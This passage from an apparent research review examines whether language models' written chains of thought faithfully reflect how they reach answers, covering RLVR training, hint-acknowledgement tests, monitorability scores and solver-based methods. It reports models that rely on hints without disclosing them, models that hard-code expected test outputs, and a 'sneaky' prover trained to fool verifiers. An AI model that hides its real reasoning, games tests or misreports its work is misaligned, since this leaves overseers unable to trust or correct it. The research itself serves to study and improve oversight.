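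### Do hard problems force the computation onto the page?

If a problem is too long for a model to solve without writing anything down, the answer must depend on the written steps, and the text should be most informative where people most need it. Emmons and colleagues, cited by Brauer and colleagues, make a related argument about monitoring. They argue that when a task requires a chain of thought, models struggle to hide what they are doing from a reader of the chain unless they get significant help.

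Theory gives the argument some support. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it writes a token. According to results that Pfau and colleagues summarise, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that can be split into parts and worked on in parallel. If the model writes down a result, its next calculation can build on it, so a long enough chain can solve problems outside this class. Dots add room for parallel work but no results to build on.

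Two results from Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model's answer depends more on its written steps when the problem is harder for that model. They had models of various sizes add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, with and without a chain of thought. The chain changed the answer more often when there were more numbers to add, and less often when the model was larger. On seven of the eight sets of multiple-choice questions, a 13-billion-parameter model also depended on its chain more than the 175-billion-parameter model did.

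Boppana and colleagues found a similar contrast between easier and harder questions. They compared how quickly the probe's accuracy improved along the chain with how quickly another language model reading the text could predict the answer. A difference near zero means the text reveals the answer as fast as it forms inside the model. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU, where many questions need only recall, and 0.012 on the harder GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so that model's text lagged well behind its activations even on GPQA.

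Even when a probe can read an answer from the activations, what the model writes next may still change that answer. In the Python example, the model abandoned an answer that the probe had read with 90% confidence. But the researchers also cut the chains short and made the models answer, as Lanham and colleagues had done, and the forced answers supported the same conclusion as the probes. GPQA is a science benchmark, so it is still an assumption that the same contrast holds for competition mathematics.

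Experiments with very small networks suggest why difficulty matters. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* trains networks on chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, where every result is the remainder after division by 97 (so −1 becomes 96). A network can get the last number from the middle expression, which takes one operation, or directly from the first, which takes two. If an experimenter replaces the written 18 with 30, a network that uses the written step should answer 11, and one that skips it should still answer 96.

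Using the written step and skipping it both fit error-free training data perfectly, but the networks learned to use it. The researchers think this is because training favours the simpler rule. As they corrupted the middle expressions in more of the training examples, the networks kept using the written step until errors reached a certain level, then switched to skipping it. The networks were more faithful when the first expression was longer, so that skipping the step required more work. A model may therefore rely on its written steps because that is easier, even when it could answer without them.

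A problem's difficulty doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the written steps. The theory covers problems that grow without limit, so it can't establish whether a particular competition problem is too long for a particular model. Models can also solve more problems without written steps as they improve, so a chain of thought that an older model needed may be optional for a newer one. DeepSeek V3 solved three in ten of the short systems of equations without writing anything, and six in ten with filler.

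Zhao and colleagues found that the larger models in their comparison had fewer decorative steps on MATH, which seems to suggest the opposite. But their models come from different developers with different training, so size may not be the reason. The measures also differ, so a large model might need its chain less often and still include fewer decorative steps when it writes one.

Even when a problem requires writing, the argument applies to the chain as a whole, not to each line. The model has to write down some intermediate results, but it can surround them with lines that don't affect the answer, and it can give a result without showing how it found it. The argument also gives little reason to trust a self-check that comes after the answer, because by then the model has already done the work that required writing.

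## Does training on verified answers make reasoning more faithful?

RLVR makes models much better at mathematics, but it has no consistent effect on the faithfulness of their written reasoning. Faithfulness rises with training in some experiments, falls in others, and in several rises early and then stalls. The effect depends largely on whether the model needs to write out its reasoning to get the answer, and on which aspect of faithfulness the experiment measures.

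### What the reward leaves open

Suppose a model can't find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs 7 and 11 unless it first writes down the hypotenuse. Attempts that include the hypotenuse earn the reward more often, so training makes them more common, and the model's answer comes to depend on what it has written. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, extend this argument to hints. If a prompt mentions that a Stanford professor favours option C, a model may do better by writing out how much weight to give that opinion, because models often struggle with logical steps they haven't written down.

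But the reward depends only on the final answer, so mentioning the professor earns nothing in itself. When a model can get the answer without the text, the reward does nothing to keep the text informative. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026; not the Yu and colleagues who studied small self-checking networks) give an extreme example in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained Llama 3.2-3B on Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs. By the end of training, its chain of thought consisted of "reasoning process here", the placeholder in the prompt's instructions.

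Limits on length may also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Chua and Evans suggest that a strong penalty for long responses could teach a model to leave out steps and do them internally.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues use two measures. *Causal Importance of Reasoning* (CIR) is a version of the test in which researchers cut a chain short and ask for an answer. They cut the chain after each of its T tokens and record the probability that the model gives to its own final answer. Call this p_k after the first k tokens and p_T after the whole chain. Then

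CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where the sum runs over every cut, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. With m as their average,

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

KL(p, m) = p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))

The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are equal and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose the probability is 0.1 during the first 80% of the text and 0.95 afterwards. The average of the two probabilities, m, is 0.525. The two KL terms are 0.41 and 0.45, so the divergence, which is their average, is 0.43. That value applies to 80% of the cuts, so CIR is about 0.34. If the probability is 0.95 throughout, CIR is 0, because the model would have given the same answer without the chain.

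The score also depends on where the decisive step comes. If the probability jumps after 20% of the text instead of 80%, CIR drops to 0.09. A model that solves the problem early and then checks its answer therefore scores lower than one that pads the text before solving it, even if the check involves real reasoning.

*Sufficiency of Reasoning* (SR) measures whether the reasoning chain contains enough to reach the answer. Yu and colleagues delete the stated answer from the chain, then ask GPT-4o-mini to work out the answer twice, once from the chain and the question and once from the chain alone. SR is 1 if the two results match and 0 otherwise.

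One task, for example, is to rotate a small grid of numbers by 810 degrees. After ordinary RLVR, Qwen2.5-3B wrote that this is the same as rotating it by 90 degrees, and that one can swap rows with columns and reverse the order. This is sensible, but the text never includes the grid, so a reader who hadn't seen the question couldn't work out the answer from it.

The recalled triangle solution shows why both measures are useful. Its four lines are enough to reach 30, so its SR is 1. But the model's answer was already 30 before it wrote them, so the solution's CIR is close to 0.

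### Forty tasks before and after training

Yu and colleagues measured the same models before and after reinforcement learning, a comparison missing from Basu and Chakraborty's table of step necessity. They chose 40 tasks, including equations, geometry, Sudoku and letter counting, from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises with automatic checkers. The main model was Qwen2.5-3B, which could follow instructions but had not been trained as a reasoning model. They trained it on 20,000 examples of each task.

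CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

Tasks with a higher CIR before training tended to have a higher CIR afterwards (rank correlation 0.40), and the link was stronger for SR (0.62). This suggests that RLVR mostly builds on the kind of text a model already writes and seldom turns a vague chain of reasoning into an informative one.

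A low CIR could be misleading, since the test forces an answer at an unnatural point. To check this, Yu and colleagues trained the model again on the same tasks with no chain of thought. On tasks where the reasoning version had ended with both CIR and SR below 0.15, the version without reasoning was on average about 5 points more accurate. On the other tasks, the reasoning version was 18 points ahead. The model could therefore learn the low-scoring tasks without writing out its reasoning. This is good evidence that the low scores aren't just an artifact of forcing an early answer, because the comparison doesn't cut any chains short.

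Training on twenty thousand examples of one kind of puzzle also makes it unusually easy for a network to learn to compute the answer directly, without relying on its written reasoning. Training on a varied mixture of problems may make this harder.

### Competition mathematics

On Math-Hard, the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, RLVR improved everything Yu and colleagues measured. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The chains also became longer and more detailed.

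The accuracy gain was 45 points, so 50 points isn't a strict threshold, and the results for their other models don't support one either. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, larger accuracy gains went with larger gains in both CIR and SR, but for the 7-billion-parameter version neither link was statistically significant. A better explanation is that these problems are hard enough for the model to benefit from writing out its work. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that answers depend more on the chain of thought when a task is harder for the model.

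Higher scores don't mean that the mathematics in the chain is valid. Yu and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a problem that asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5. The trained model described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), the first two of which lie outside the region. It took the base as 6 and the height as 1.5, and also got 4.5.

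The reasoning in this text reaches the right number from the wrong shape. The model may have got the answer by chance, or it may have arrived at 4.5 first and then chosen a triangle to fit.

### Two repairs

Yu and colleagues tried to improve the chains on eight tasks where CIR and SR had ended near zero, mostly logic puzzles and operations on grids or binary numbers. They first had o3-mini write solutions as if teaching a student, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the reasoning in these solutions but not the final answers. Then they ran RLVR as before.

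| Example solutions before RLVR | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

A few examples made a large difference, and both measures kept rising during the reinforcement learning. Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. This doesn't show that more faithful text makes a model more accurate, because the model also learned how to solve the puzzles from the examples. Part of the gain in SR is unsurprising, since o3-mini was prompted to write solutions that a verifier could follow. The gain in CIR is more informative, because a model could copy the style of these solutions without using the reasoning it writes.

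The other repair needs no examples from a stronger model. Yu and colleagues added one of the measures to the reward:

reward = answer score + α × SR, or answer score + β × CIR

Both α and β worked best at 1. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. On the rotation task, the model trained with the CIR reward wrote out the grid before and after rotating it.

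A model could earn the SR reward just by copying the question into its reasoning chain. Yu and colleagues therefore removed any paraphrase of the question, measured SR again, and found that it had still improved.

Neither added reward measures whether the steps are correct, and some of the resulting chains are nonsense. In one task, the model must work out how many swaps it takes to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The model trained with the CIR reward filled two long lists with numbers such as 992 and 210 and answered 557, though the string appears to have had only 11 characters. Even so, its answer may well have depended on this nonsensical reasoning.

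### Do reasoning models admit more?

Chua and Evans planted hints in MMLU questions and found that three reasoning models acknowledged the hints' influence much more often than ordinary models from the same developers. Another language model judged the chains of thought, counting only those that described the hint's effect on the answer, not those that merely repeated the hint. When a hint giving a professor's opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning models from Qwen and Google did so 47% and 68% of the time, and the highest rate for an ordinary model was 13%.

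The reasoning models' advantage was smaller for less legitimate influences. Some prompts marked the right answer in each worked example with a black square, then marked one option in the new question the same way. The reasoning models acknowledged following the square 17% to 35% of the time, compared with 3% for the best ordinary model. When a user objected by asking "Are you sure?", hardly any model acknowledged that the objection had changed its answer.

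Reasoning models write chains two to five times as long, so they might mention hints just because they mention more things in general. Chua and Evans therefore also counted cases where a model claimed an influence that hadn't changed its answer, and the reasoning models still did better overall.

These results don't isolate the effect of RLVR. Developers usually train ordinary models with *reward models*, networks that score whole responses according to what people prefer, and this may teach them to leave out any mention of hints. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o act as a reward model and rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer. Excluding ties, it preferred the response that didn't acknowledge the hint 63% to 71% of the time. GPT-4o is only a stand-in for the reward models developers used, but the result makes it plausible that the gap between DeepSeek-V3's 7% and R1's 59% comes partly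 from V3's own training and not only from RLVR.

Training a model to imitate a reasoning model can also produce most of the difference. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's responses, without reinforcement learning for reasoning. That model acknowledged the professor 48% of the time, while the original Llama hardly ever did.

### Early gains that level off

Following one model through training isolates the effect of RLVR better, as Yanda Chen and colleagues did in their 2025 work on hints. According to *Lie to Me*, models acknowledged hints modestly more often as outcome-based reinforcement learning progressed, then levelled off. When the training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Lie to Me* cites this as a sign that such training separates behaviour from stated reasoning. The low rate after training shows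 that a model can learn to rely on a hint without learning to report it, though it doesn't show that training lowered the rate.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found a similar curve and examined what shapes it. They trained two small models that could already write long chains, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. At various points they planted hints in test questions and had another language model read the chains and decide whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their score for monitorability is

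(share of influenced answers the reader catches) × (share of uninfluenced answers it clears)

A reader that catches 80% of the influenced answers and correctly clears 75% of the others gives a score of 0.60.

The gains depended heavily on the training data. This table shows the change in the score, averaged over the two models, on science, code and general-knowledge questions:

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
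|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Training on mathematics alone helped at first, but some of the gain later disappeared. The early figures somewhat overstate the gain, because Xiong and colleagues took the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps and measured later changes from that peak. Still, the difference between training on mathematics alone and training on the full mixture is large enough to suggest that variety in the training problems matters.

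Instruction-following exercises, which require a response to meet stated constraints, were especially useful. Adding 600 training steps on them after 600 on the other three subjects raised Qwen3-4B's monitorability to 0.64, compared with a peak of 0.54 without them. Better instruction-following didn't predict higher monitorability, so the benefit seems to come from practising on these exercises.

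The difficulty of the mathematics problems also mattered. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.45 on mathematics questions after training on problems it could solve at least half the time, but only 0.06 after training on problems it solved at most half the time. Xiong and colleagues think that success was too rare on the hard problems for the model to form consistent habits.

They also found that monitorability tended to be higher at checkpoints where the models' entropy was lower, meaning that their word choice had become more predictable. Higher monitorability was also associated with more attention to the prompt, both while writing the chain and while giving the answer, but usually with less attention from the answer to the chain. A model that attends more to the prompt may be more likely to mention a hint in it without relying any more on its own reasoning.

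But attention is weak evidence of what causes an answer, and another of the paper's tests suggests the opposite. The researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a reasoning chain and checked whether the final answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher monitorability also did better on this test in most subjects. The link was less consistent for the smaller model. So the paper's claim that the gains don't come from stronger reliance on the reasoning looks too strong for Qwen3-4B.

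It is uncertain whether these patterns hold for much larger models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, but observing a change in a finished model isn't enough to determine which part of its training caused it.

### A fall after fine-tuning

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*. They start the model's chain of thought with a flawed argument for a particular wrong answer, let the model continue, and compare the result with its normal response. A pair of responses counts as faithful if it meets two conditions:

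- in both responses, the reasoning and the answer agree, or the text openly identifies the mistake behind any change of mind;
- the planted argument changes the conclusion of the reasoning or the final answer.

They applied this test to two families of open models at different stages of training.

| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.33% | 65.87% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.05% | 61.38% |
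| RLVR | 58.74% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RLVR | 46.32% | 50.93% |

Adding RLVR after fine-tuning lowered the score by 13.7 points for MiMo and 10.5 for Olmo, but RLVR without fine-tuning barely changed MiMo's score.

In mathematics, the measure can count a model as unfaithful for correcting the planted argument. Suppose the planted argument in the triangle question says that the hypotenuse is 5 + 12 = 17 and the perimeter is 34. A model that accepts this and answers 34 counts as faithful. A model that answers 30 without comment counts as unfaithful, which is reasonable because its answer contradicts its text. But a model that writes "that's wrong, the hypotenuse is 13" and answers 30 also counts as unfaithful, because the planted argument didn't change its answer.

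If RLVR makes a model better at catching errors, its score can fall even when it reports every correction. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Han and colleagues found that most failures across the 12 models in their main test came from inconsistent text, not from planted arguments that had no influence. It could explain some of the drop, especially in mathematics, where a model usually has to correct a wrong step before it can reach the right answer.

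Mathematics was one of the lowest-scoring subjects in their test, with an average of 28% compared with 70% for legal questions. MiMo scored 33.5% on mathematics after RLVR alone and 7.1% after fine-tuning and RLVR. Han and colleagues attribute the low scores in subjects like this to silent corrections, as in the patched triangle solution.

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, found a similar decline in agreement between reasoning and answers when they trained models that answer questions about images. As accuracy rose, the reasoning more often supported a different answer from the one the model gave. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, report that rewarding only the answer led small reasoning models to write more steps that the source text didn't support, which is closer to a failure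 of validity than of faithfulness. Neither paper studies mathematics.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments measure different behaviours, and training can move these in opposite directions within one model. Suppose a model learns to read its prompt more carefully and to distrust mistakes in its own text. It will mention hints more often, which should raise its score on Xiong and colleagues' measure, but it will also resist planted arguments, which should lower its score on Han and colleagues' measure. Its CIR could rise or fall, depending on how early in the chain it settles on an answer. All three results would be correct, but saying only that RLVR "improves" or "reduces" faithfulness would hide the difference between them.

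The studies also use different kinds of models. Chua and Evans compare finished models that developers had trained in several ways. Xiong and colleagues start with models that already write long chains of reasoning, while Yu and colleagues start with one that doesn't. The quality of a model's text before training on verified answers partly predicts its quality afterward, so the same reward can produce good chains in one model and placeholders in another.

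A hard problem can make a model depend more on what it writes while making it less likely to mention a shortcut it took. A model that can't solve a problem internally has to use its chain, which should raise CIR. But it is also most likely to use a planted hint when it can't find the answer itself. Xiong and colleagues found lower monitorability on GPQA questions than on easier science questions from MMLU, and on larger logic puzzles than on smaller ones.

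Even after allowing for these differences, two findings conflict. Yu and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning on good solutions made the later RLVR improve the chains, whereas Han and colleagues found that RLVR after fine-tuning made them worse. The studies used different tasks, models, measures and amounts of fine-tuning. Applying both measures to the same checkpoints, and counting openly reported corrections as faithful, would show whether the models had become less faithful or only harder to mislead.

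## Can prompts, step rewards or outside solvers make reasoning faithful?

Methods for making reasoning faithful have had mixed results. Developers can train a model to disclose more of the hints that swayed its answer, with little or no loss of accuracy. They can also have a solver do the calculation, so that the written steps actually produce the answer. Prompts and worked examples have achieved much less. None of these methods shows why the model wrote the steps it did, and only some of the experiments used mathematics.

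### Examples, fine-tuning and edited activations

In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) tried three methods on algebra problems from AQuA, logic questions from LogiQA and questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. To measure faithfulness, they adapted Lanham and colleagues' test, giving the model its own chain of thought one step at a time and recording the probability of its final answer after each step. The score is the area above the resulting curve, so it measures only how much the answer causally depends on the chain. A probability of 0.2 during the first half of the chain and 1 during the second gives a score of 0.4, while a probability of 1 throughout gives a score of 0.

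Putting high-scoring chains into the prompt as worked examples raised the models' scores in nearly every case, but accuracy often fell. Ley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on chains it had written itself:

| Training material | AQuA accuracy | AQuA score | LogiQA accuracy | LogiQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.64 | 47% | 0.40 |
| Questions and correct answers, no chains | 60% | 0.65 | 38% | 0.38 |
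| All of the model's chains | 57% | 0.62 | 46% | 0.49 |
| Only the highest-scoring chains | 58% | 0.62 | 43% | 0.51 |

The margins of error are about 5 points for accuracy and 0.02 to 0.03 for the scores, so fine-tuning had no measurable effect on algebra. On logic questions the score rose from 0.40 to 0.51, but training on all the chains raised it almost as much, so selecting the most faithful examples contributed little.

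To edit activations in Llama 3 8B, Ley and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head, a component that lets one token draw on others. Each probe predicted whether a chain would score above the median. They then shifted the activations of the two, four or eight most informative heads, each in the direction its probe linked to high scores. No setting clearly improved both accuracy and the score, and the best settings differed between datasets.

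GPT-4 was more accurate than the other models but scored lower on faithfulness. It did as well on TruthfulQA without a chain of thought as with one, so its low score there partly follows from how the measure defines faithfulness. A model's score on this measure can fall just because the model gets better at the task.

### Routing the answer through the text

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes attempts to weaken the shortcut from the question to the answer during reinforcement learning. The model writes its attempts and earns its rewards as usual. Only the update that follows is different, and the paper compares four versions:

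- an *update mask* stops the answer's tokens from drawing directly on the question when the update is calculated;
- a *gradient mask* leaves that connection open but removes the learning signal that would strengthen it;
- *CoT Gradient* lets only the tokens in the chain contribute directly to changes in the network's weights;
- *FACT* distorts the network's internal representation of the question and trains the model to cope with the distortion.

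In one experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed the guess but seldom mentioned it. With each of the four alternatives, the guessed number appeared in the reasoning chain much more often. This is only weak evidence of faithful reasoning, because the model can write the guessed number in the chain as if it had calculated it.

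The researchers therefore altered the number, either in the prompt or in the chain, and measured how far each change shifted the probabilities of the possible answers. They combined the two shifts into

(shift from chain − shift from prompt) / (shift from chain + shift from prompt)

Shifts of 0.6 and 0.2 would give 0.5, which means the answer follows the chain more than the prompt. The value became increasingly negative with ordinary training but stayed near or above zero with the two masks and CoT Gradient, so these models relied more on the chain than those with ordinary training did.

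A second experiment is closer to normal mathematics training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model without hints on DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000 problems, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. They tried only CoT Gradient here, because the masks needed too much computation. Accuracy without hints was the same as after ordinary training, and the model followed wrong hints about as often. As ordinary training went on, models that followed a hint acknowledged it less and less, but with CoT Gradient the rate of explicit acknowledgement held steady.

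Better disclosure doesn't stop a model from taking shortcuts. In a code-repair task, models passed the visible tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. Three of the four methods made this much easier to see in the reasoning chain, but the models kept hard-coding outputs.

Making a model take its answer from its written reasoning also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning shows how the model found the answer. A model could recall the triangle's perimeter, write the usual four lines and copy its final answer from the last one. The answer would come from the written steps, as the method intends, but those steps would misreport how the model found it.

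### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain if it helps another model predict what the first model would do on an altered question. Pres and colleagues proposed training on the same general principle. In the main version, the procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and answers it again without the cue.
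2. A second model, the *simulator*, reads the first question, chain and answer, and predicts the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its chain to state the cue's influence openly. It has up to ten attempts to produce a chain from which the simulator predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the successful chains more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

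A model can't earn the reward by always attributing its answer to the cue. If the cue made no difference, that explanation will lead the simulator to wrongly predict a different answer.

One question was whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut after he had said he was saving it, and the user suggested that it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B noted the user's opinion in its chain of thought, then argued that the offence was minor and agreed, without stating that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it still deferred to the user but stated the reason, writing that such behaviour is usually judged unacceptable, but "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective".

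Hase and Potts measured disclosure as the square root of the monitorability score that Xiong and colleagues used, with the simulator as the reader. Training raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator caught 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. Accuracy usually changed by at most 1 or 2 points.

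Prompts improved faithfulness much less than training did. Hase and Potts gave Qwen3-235B a definition of faithfulness, asked it for exhaustive reasoning, or described the test it would face. Describing the test helped, but training still beat the best prompt by 25 points. Similarly, Basu and Chakraborty found that asking a model to justify every step barely changed how much its answer depended on those steps.

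However, the gains carried over to new cues that argued for an answer but barely to cues that argued against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% on cues that argued for an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues that argued against one.

Hase and Potts also trained models on more general changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least". This training improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, even for a simulator without access to the chain. On the other two, access to the chain added 1.5 points to the simulator's accuracy before training, and 2.4 and 3 points afterwards.

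General changes to the question are more relevant to mathematics. If a model had only recalled its answer for legs of 5 and 12 and then failed with legs of 7 and 11, its written derivation would mislead the simulator, and the model would lose the reward. In principle, this training could discourage recalled solutions that look like derivations. Hase and Potts used no dataset devoted to mathematics, so they didn't test this.

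A reward for predictability should be combined with a reward for accuracy, because a model that always chose option A, and said that it always did, would be easy to predict but useless. Pres and colleagues recommend adding an ordinary accuracy objective to the consistency objective to rule out such trivial solutions. Hase and Potts used no accuracy reward and suspect that adding one would recover the small loss.

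### A reward that missed its target

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, report a failed attempt to reward causal dependence directly. Their task isn't mathematical. Qwen3-8B reads a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak now or stay silent. The reward was

r = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

where *correct* is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The term *dep* is 1 if the model's decision after its full reasoning differs from its decision when the reasoning is cut short. A right decision therefore earned 1.3 if it depended on the full text, and 1 if it didn't.

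Neither the model's decisions nor the faithfulness of its reasoning improved measurably. On a 0-to-1 measure that gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent, the model scored 0.536 before training, 0.520 after training for accuracy alone, and 0.549 after training with the added reward. Repeated runs of the same training differed by more than these scores did. Even the dependence that the reward targeted didn't increase.

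Mendi and Bent first explain that, with reasoning switched off, the model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Cutting its reasoning short pushed it towards the same behaviour, and replacing the missing text with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions. A model could therefore earn the bonus because it needed an intact passage of reasoning, whatever the passage said.

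The content did have some effect. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning, instead of using filler throughout, moved decisions back towards those the model made with its full reasoning. A better reward might depend only on this difference in effect between real text and filler, and Mendi and Bent suggest such rewards for future work.

Yu and colleagues had more success with added rewards, which raised the targeted measures without reducing accuracy. But one of their trained models filled its reasoning chain with meaningless numbers, so a reward can increase dependence without checking the chain's content.

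### Making solutions easier to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) aimed for *legibility*, or reasoning that is clear and easy to check. They repeatedly trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, while a "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect ones that fooled it. The verifier had to get better at spotting persuasive mistakes, and the helpful prover had to write solutions that a small model could follow.

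As training went on, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's, so training also produced more convincing wrong solutions.

Easier checking helps anyone who relies on the mathematics, but it helps them judge whether the reasoning is valid, not whether it is faithful. More generally, rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable can make that reasoning less informative, because the model may learn to leave out whatever would lower its reward.

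### Letting a solver do the calculation

Having a separate program calculate the answer prevents a model from misreporting how it did the calculation itself. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lyu and colleagues had a language model write a reasoning chain that a deterministic solver could run. *Logic-LM* (2023) uses a similar design for logic problems. The model translates the problem into a formal language, a solver works out the result, and a language model or a set of rules turns the result back into ordinary language.

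Suppose a cinema charges $9 for adults and $5 for children, and sells 40 tickets for $300. How many of the tickets were for adults? The model might write

a + c = 40

9a + 5c = 300

and the solver would return a = 25 and c = 15. The answer of 25 came from these two equations and nothing else. Anyone can change a number, run the solver again and see the effect. The calculation is faithful by construction, which no test of an ordinary chain of thought can establish.

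*Logic-LM* claims this guarantee only when the model has translated the problem correctly, but that condition mixes faithfulness with validity. If the model swapped the two prices, the solver would wrongly return 15 adult tickets, but the equations would still show exactly how it got that answer, and a careful reader could find the mistake.

The guarantee doesn't cover how the model chose its equations. The model may have worked through the story sentence by sentence, matched it to a similar textbook problem, or even settled on 25 first and written equations to fit. In the extreme case, it could write "a = 25" as its whole program. The solver would return 25, and the program would accurately show how the solver got that answer without explaining how the model did.

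It also matters whether the system returns the solver's result as its final answer. If it does, the program produced that answer. But if the system compares the solver's result with an answer the model worked out separately, agreement shows only that the program is one way to reach that answer. Ley and colleagues describe Lyu and colleagues' method as this kind of comparison, and object that it doesn't ensure the chain captures the model's internal computation.

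Translation is also the weak point in newer systems. *SymbolLKG* (2026) feeds the solver's error messages back to the model until the program runs or the time limit is reached. This catches programs that fail to run, but not those that run and misstate the problem, such as one with the cinema prices swapped. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that models can make mistakes in translation, and adds a looser form of reasoning for problems where the strict one fails. As with Lean proofs, someone still has to check that the formal version states the intended problem.

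### Faithful to a document or an image

Several papers that report gains in "faithfulness" use the word to mean agreement with a source. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) call a step faithful if it uses only the evidence needed to answer the question. In successful attempts, supported steps get full credit and unsupported ones get less. In failed attempts, unsupported steps take the full penalty. They trained models on questions that require combining facts from several documents, and also tested them on the math benchmarks GSM8K and MATH-500. Accuracy on these benchmarks rose by more than 10 points on average, and the rate of wrong answers fell by 8.4.

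Some of the fall in wrong answers may come from declining to answer. The reward for a right answer equals the model's original rate of wrong answers, and the penalty for a wrong one equals its original rate of right answers. Refusing an answerable question earns 0. For a model that starts with 60% right and 30% wrong, answering such a question pays only if

0.3p − 0.6(1 − p) > 0

where p is its chance of being right, so p has to exceed two thirds. This is a sensible incentive for honesty, but neither it nor the check for evidence compares the written steps with the model's computation.

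Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, trained models that use a search engine. They measured whether each search followed from the model's written thoughts, whether the thoughts used what the search found, and whether the last thoughts supported the answer. Rewarding such agreement improved the use of retrieved information by about 14% and support for the answer by about 7.7%, and accuracy on question-answering tasks rose too. All three measures compare one piece of text with another, so a recalled solution whose last line gives the right answer would pass the third.

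One of these papers does find that self-reflection makes reasoning more "faithful". Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, studied models that answer questions about images. A detector looks for the first step that misdescribes the image, and the model rewrites that step and continues from there. On MMVP, a test of visual perception, this had the following effect on a 7-billion-parameter model:

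| Who detects the errors | Image descriptions that are wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| The model itself | 6.5% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |

Most of the improvement required a stronger model to find the errors. Similarly, in the early experiments on mathematics, models could rarely find their own mistakes. Accuracy also rose, but only with Claude.

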